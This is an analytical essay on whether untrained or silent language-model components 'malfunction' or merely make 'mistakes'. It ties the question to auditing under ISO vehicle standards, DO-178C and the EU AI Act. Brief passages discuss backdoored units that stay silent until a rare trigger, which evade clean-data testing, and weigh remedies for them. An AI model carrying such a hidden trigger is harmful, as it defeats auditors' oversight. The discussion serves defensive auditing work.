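Mistake theory, a recent framework in the philosophy of biology, distinguishes mistakes from malfunctions. An organism makes a mistake when it does something that threatens its ability to act effectively in its environment. A malfunction requires damage, disease or breakdown that leaves a part unable to perform its function. For example, a healthy broody hen with normal eyesight may try to hatch a golf ball, because hens can't tell some round objects from eggs. She has made a mistake without any malfunction. The theory also recognizes mere failures, such as being crushed by an avalanche, which happen to an organism without its doing anything.

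By analogy, a language model might give a wrong reply even though none of its components has malfunctioned. Claude Opus 5's response to "see the below" followed by a dash looks like an example. The model apparently treated the prompt as unfinished text and completed it, and nothing suggests that any component malfunctioned.

A dead unit or an unused expert makes no mistake by being idle, because it does nothing. The model may still make a mistake because that component is idle, for example by missing a phrase that the unit could have detected. The router could also make a mistake by sending a token to an expert that has never received one, even if the router is working exactly as training shaped it to.

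One objection is that mistake theory gets its standard from what organisms need to survive, reproduce and flourish, and a language model doesn't flourish by repeating a username. The standard could instead come from people, who want the model to repeat the text they type. But if this gives the whole model a function, its parts may have functions too. Since embedding rows help the model repeat text, perhaps each row should help with its own token. An untrained row would fail to do this, so the model's mistake would come from a malfunction after all.

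The example of the hen gives a way to resist this step. She should sit on eggs, and her eyes help her find them, but it doesn't follow that her eyes should be able to distinguish eggs from golf balls. No hen's eyes can do that, so hers don't fall short of the standard for hens' eyes. The same reasoning applies to tasks that embedding rows generally do badly, such as counting characters. It works less well for repetition, which most rows support easily. An untrained row falls short of the others there, much as the eyes of a hen born blind fall short of other hens' eyes.

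Mistake theory also counts malformed limbs as malfunctioning, so a part can malfunction without ever having worked. It must still have a function, and mistake theory by design leaves open where functions come from. On a selected-effect account, one can consistently hold that the model made a mistake but the untrained row didn't malfunction, because the row never had a function. Someone who agrees with Dong and Piccinini, and who counts the row among those that typed text can reach, must conclude that the row malfunctioned too.

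## What the answer changes for auditing

An auditor might examine a model part by part and compare what each part does with what training shaped it to do. This comparison doesn't work for an untrained embedding row, because training never shaped it to do anything. The same token's output row passes even when a user asks for the token and gets the wrong word, because the row is still doing what training shaped it to do.

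The auditor therefore needs a standard for the whole system, for example that the model can repeat any short string a user types. The auditor can test this without deciding what any row is for. If the model fails, the auditor can look for the parts responsible, and a part can be responsible without malfunctioning. A part's history matters later, when someone has to choose a repair.

The standard also has to apply to each vocabulary entry separately, because an average over ordinary text would hide failures caused by rare tokens. If 1,000 tokens always cause a failure, but each occurs only once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, together they cause one failure per million tokens.

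### Hazards without a malfunction

Car makers already work with two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that divide hazards according to whether something malfunctioned. One of them, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, addresses hazards that result from the malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. FAME's *Malfunctioning behaviour* (2024), an entry in a glossary for automated driving, defines this as a failure or unintended behaviour of a component or system "with respect to its design intent". Whether a component malfunctions therefore depends on what its designers intended, and its history is relevant only as evidence of that intent.

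ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without the faults that ISO 26262 deals with. ISO (2022) explains that systems that sense their surroundings can behave dangerously in this way, and that the problem is particularly relevant to machine learning. The underlying weakness, called a "functional insufficiency", is either a gap in the specification or a lack of capability in the system. A "triggering condition" is the circumstance that turns this weakness into dangerous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification doesn't include it.

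An untrained token fits this scheme well. Suppose a car uses a language model to read temporary road signs, and one sign contains a place name whose token is untrained. The model reads the name as an unrelated word, and the car turns into a closed road. The computer has no fault, and the weights are the ones the developers released. The sign is the triggering condition. The specification was insufficient if the developers never specified that the model should read such names, and the model's performance was insufficient if they did. In either case, the engineers can address the hazard without deciding whether the token's embedding row malfunctioned.

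The border between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It treats them separately because ISO 26262 covers departures from intended functionality that is assumed to be safe. An engineer who considers the row faulty would still need the measures in ISO 21448 to address it.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines a weakness as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to dangerous behaviour or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. Until someone establishes this, the weakness is only a "potential" functional insufficiency. The standard applies only to road vehicles, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that garbles a username. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, so a backdoor that an attacker plants in a car's software would come under ISO/SAE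 21434 instead. The 2022 text is still the first edition, but ISO has marked it for revision since October 2025.

### Dead, deactivated and extraneous code

DO-178C, the guidance that developers of aircraft software have followed since 2011, has categories for individual parts of a program. The US aviation regulator's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (FAA, 2014) notes that DO-178C revised the definitions of dead and deactivated code to correct common misconceptions, and added the term "extraneous code".

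Deactivated code is included by design but is not meant to run in the current configuration. According to Johnson's *Software Development*, the previous edition, DO-178B, requires developers to describe how they ensure nobody can enable such code on the target computer. Extraneous code results from an error. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), it may or may not be possible to run it, and dead code is the part of it that is in the finished program but can't run. Developers should remove extraneous code, but they may keep it in the source if they show that it doesn't reach the finished program and have procedures to keep it out of future releases.

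Vocabulary entries fall into these categories quite naturally:

| Vocabulary entry | Closest kind of code | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Padding row | deactivated | the tokenizer can't select it |
| Reserved token | deactivated | typed text can't select it |
| Emoji token that the tokenizer never produces | dead | nothing else depends on it |
| Username such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" | extraneous, but not dead | what the model does when a user types it |

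The analogy with extraneous code is weakest for the username. A program no longer has to handle code that a developer has deleted, but people can still type the username after its token is deleted, and the model then has to process it as a sequence of smaller tokens.

NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* defines dead code more broadly, to include code that runs but whose result nothing uses. By this definition, a unit with outgoing weights of zero would be dead however often it activated. Silence in a test would not make a unit dead under either definition, because another input might activate it and later layers might then use its output.

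### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

European law puts more weight on the harm than on the fault. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
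- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets a malfunction as "any function of the AI system not performing as intended", or as performance below what the provider stated in its technical documentation. It also warns against strictly separating incidents from malfunctions, and gives misclassification and unexpected system behaviour as examples. A strange reply to an untrained token would therefore count as an incident or a malfunction, whichever theory of function is correct. But it would be a serious incident only if one of the listed harms followed.

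That could happen without anyone noticing a strange reply. The Commission's examples of reportable infringements include a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. If a scoring system processed those names poorly because their tokens were under-trained, the failure could meet the definition, provided it affected people on a large scale. Under the draft, the failure must be a direct or indirect cause of the harm. The draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use. An applicant's surname is clearly expected input, but deliberately malformed bytes probably aren't.

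The draft deals only with high-risk systems. A separate article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the definition of a serious incident seems to have kept its main elements. That September, Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) still used the same kinds of harm to assess a case in which OpenAI's agents had filled a disused wiki with their messages. OpenAI had filed a report, but Hennis concluded that the case did not obviously meet the definition.

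*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It points out that several systems can cause harm by reacting to each other, even if none fails on its own. The mismatch between GPT-J's tokenizer and its training text is a small example of the same problem inside one product.

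### What an auditor can list and test

DO-178C includes exhaustive input testing among its alternative methods, and this is practical for a vocabulary. An auditor can check whether the tokenizer can produce each entry, look for signs of disuse in the weights, and then ask the model to repeat and spell it. If this takes too long, the auditor can use the embedding indicators to choose a shortlist of tokens to test, though this will miss some glitch tokens. A pass applies only to the prompts in the test, since a model may repeat a token correctly but misread it in the middle of a contract.

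Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer, and real prompts often contain thousands of tokens. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, which can form about 40 billion sequences of two tokens and 8 quadrillion of three. At a million sequences per second, testing the pairs would take about 11 hours and testing the triples about 260 years.

An auditor can easily list the units in a model, but not all the inputs that might activate a silent one. Occasionally a proof can replace the search. In most OPT models, a normalization step comes before each block of units and produces a vector z of d numbers whose length is at most √d. Write v for a unit's weights and c for its bias, after absorbing that step's fixed constants into both. The unit's sum can't exceed

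‖v‖ · √d + c

so the unit can never activate if c is below −‖v‖ · √d. With d = 4,096 and ‖v‖ = 1, the bias would have to be below −64. Few trained units are likely to have such a large negative bias, so this test will probably settle very few cases. If c is −2, for example, the unit might still activate, or z might never point in a direction that activates it.

An auditor can also search for an activating input by starting with some text and repeatedly changing it to raise the unit's sum. The search has to use the sum rather than the output, because the output of a silent ReLU unit has a gradient of zero. Finding an activating input proves that the unit can activate, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it can't, since a better search might have succeeded.

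### How much a long silence proves

For ordinary text, an auditor can at least put a limit on how often a silent unit activates. Let q be the probability that the unit activates on a randomly chosen token. The probability that it stays silent on N independent tokens is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest activation rate that a 95% limit still allows:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

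A unit that was silent on one billion tokens could therefore still activate about three times per billion, or 3,000 times in a trillion tokens of the same kind. The OPT test used a little over 20 million tokens, so its limit is about one activation per 7 million tokens. At that rate, a unit could have activated up to about 27,000 times over OPT's 180 billion training tokens, if it behaved the same way throughout.

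Tokens in real text aren't independent, which weakens the evidence. If a unit responds to a rare subject, its activations will cluster in the few documents about it, so treating each document as one sample is safer. A billion tokens might be a million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the unit is inactive on all of them, the upper limit is three activating documents per million. At that limit, a trillion tokens would include 3,000 such documents, each of which could activate the unit many times.

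The 95% also applies to one unit at a time. If an auditor wants a limit that holds for M silent units together, a cautious formula is

q ≈ ln(M / 0.05) / N

For 10,000 units this is about 12/N, four times the limit for a single unit.

These limits don't apply to text of a different kind, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), a study of networks with backdoors, illustrates how a unit can be inactive on clean data because it was trained to respond only to a rare trigger. Anyone who knows the trigger can activate such a unit on the first attempt. Inactivity on clean tokens therefore can't show that a unit was never trained, however many tokens an auditor runs.

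There is a more direct test for developers who kept the model's starting weights, or can recreate them from the random seed. Weight decay shrinks a component's weights but doesn't change their direction. If data never updated the component, its present weights w(T) and starting weights w(0) still point the same way, so

w(T) · w(0) / (‖w(T)‖ · ‖w(0)‖) = 1

apart from rounding. A lower value means that something other than decay changed the weights. It doesn't show when this happened or what the component learned, but saved copies of the model from different stages of training can narrow that down. An outside auditor usually needs the developers' help for this test, because a released model normally comes without its starting weights. The test also can't be used on weights that started at zero, as biases often do, although any that are no longer zero must have changed during training.

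### Neuron coverage

Software engineers have long used branch coverage to find parts of a program that their tests missed. ISO 26262 defines it as the percentage of a program's branches that run during a test. An "if" statement has two branches, so a test in which its condition is always true covers half of them. Low coverage can reveal dead code as well as gaps in the tests. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* warns that running untested code by accident is a significant risk.

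Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks in *DeepXplore*. The neuron coverage of a set of test inputs is

(number of units that exceed a threshold on at least one input) / (number of units)

DeepXplore took several networks that did the same task and altered inputs both to make the networks disagree and to activate units that had so far been inactive. A disagreement meant that at least one network was probably wrong, so nobody had to label the new inputs. The program found thousands of errors, including cases where a driving network would have steered into a guard rail.

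These results show that the search as a whole works, but not that coverage is a good measure of a test. In ordinary code, a branch that was never run during testing can contain a mistake that the tests could not have found. Units are not separate in the way branches are, since a network's errors can come from unusual combinations of units that all activate regularly. A unit also counts as fully covered after one activation, whatever it then does to the output.

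Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to existing attack methods that rewarded activating a wider range of units, then compared the resulting test inputs. Higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular answers. Forcing silent units to activate had apparently made the inputs less like those a user would supply.

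Later work mostly supports this criticism. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison using a larger model and higher-resolution images. They confirmed that coverage-guided methods found defects less effectively than methods that follow gradients towards an error. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed a replacement that measures how varied a whole layer's outputs are. They report that it tracks the diversity of a test set for text as well as images. This makes it a better measure of a test, but it doesn't assess individual silent units.

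Low neuron coverage doesn't necessarily mean that a language model was tested poorly. In the OPT test, coverage was below 30% in some layers, but the silent units may simply detect rare phrases. Coverage is more useful as a list of units that the test never activated than as a score. NASA similarly advises engineers who can't reach 100% code coverage to document the reason and assess the risk.

### Matching the remedy to the history

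NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* recommends an analysis of what unused code does and of the costs and benefits of leaving it in place. For a network component, the analysis should begin with its history:

| History | Example | First remedy to consider | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data never updated it | embedding row of a reserved token | restrict input | text that mentions the token needs another encoding |
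| Data updated it only as a wrong answer | output row of an absent username | leave it, or retrain if users need the token | new examples |
| Data updated it a few times | embedding row of a rare word | reroute, then retrain | longer inputs |
| It was active early and then fell silent | dead unit | record and monitor | storage and privacy |
| It is well trained but rarely runs | backup head | leave it and record its role | computation that rarely affects the answer |
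| It is well trained but rarely runs | backdoor | remove, or retrain | possible damage to other abilities |

**Restricting input** works best for entries that users never need. A developer can make the tokenizer encode a reserved token's name as ordinary text when a user types it, so that people can write about the token without activating it. Restricting a username or an Abkhaz word would be a poor remedy, because it would stop people from using their own names or language. Restricting input also doesn't help with an unknown backdoor, because nobody knows which phrase to block.

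**Rerouting**, as in GlitchPatch and STRING, doesn't change the weights, so it is quick to undo if it goes wrong. But a token swap leaves the original row in the model, so the lookup that makes the swap has to run everywhere the model does. A program that supplies token numbers directly and bypasses the lookup can still reach the bad row.

**Retraining** corrects the row and suits tokens that people use. In a model with separate tables, developers can train just the token's embedding row on text that contains the token, without changing how the model processes any other text. In a model with a tied table, the same change also alters the token's score at every prediction, so developers must check that the token doesn't start appearing in unrelated answers. They also need suitable text, which may be scarce for a rare word and unwanted for a username from a filtered forum. Once training has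 adapted the row to its token, the selected-effect account no longer rules out a malfunction, and a later auditor can compare what the row does with what it was trained to do.

A dead unit is a poor candidate for retraining. Its gradient is zero, so the developers would first have to raise its bias or change its input. They have little reason to revive it rather than train a new unit, unless saved copies of the model show that it once did something useful.

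**Removal** can't be checked by rerunning the same tests if the unit was silent on them, even though silent units look the safest to remove. A ReLU unit that output zero on every test input contributed nothing to the results, so deleting it can't change them, and passing the tests again is no evidence that the deletion was safe. The unit may have been the model's only detector for a rare phrase. To have any chance of noticing the loss, the developers would need new text chosen to include rare words and subjects. A unit whose activation function rarely outputs exactly zero is easier to check, since removing it usually changes the results at least slightly.

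Backup heads make removal riskier still. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, its failure may lower the score by only 0.2 while the backups are there. If an auditor has already deleted them because they seemed to contribute little, the same failure lowers the score by the full 0.5. NASA's advice to check whether other processes use a piece of code before removing it also applies to model components, but the check has to include conditions in which other parts are damaged. For example, developers who plan to round a model's weights should test the pruned model both before and after rounding.

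**Recording and monitoring** is the best choice when an auditor can't establish a component's history. The developers keep a list of silent units and little-used experts, and save the prompt that first activates each one. They can then rerun the prompt with the component switched off to see what it contributed. If a unit stays silent through 10 billion tokens of real use, treated as independent, the upper limit on its activation rate in that use falls to about three in 10 billion. However, the developers have to store some users' prompts, which may be private, and they learn about a harmful activation only after it has happened.

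Such records could help to identify near misses. The AI Act doesn't mention these, but Hennis points out that the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does, for example as a possible reason for a provider to reassess its safety framework. A garbled username would hardly qualify, but a near miss might be a case where a long-inactive pathway produced dangerous instructions and a filter caught them.

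Developers should save a copy of the weights before they repair anything. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, providers of high-risk systems are to inform the authorities after a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. In judging whether a change could do so, one listed factor is whether it alters components directly involved in the incident. Retraining a bad row would overwrite the values that led to the failure, and with them most of the evidence about whether training had ever updated the row.
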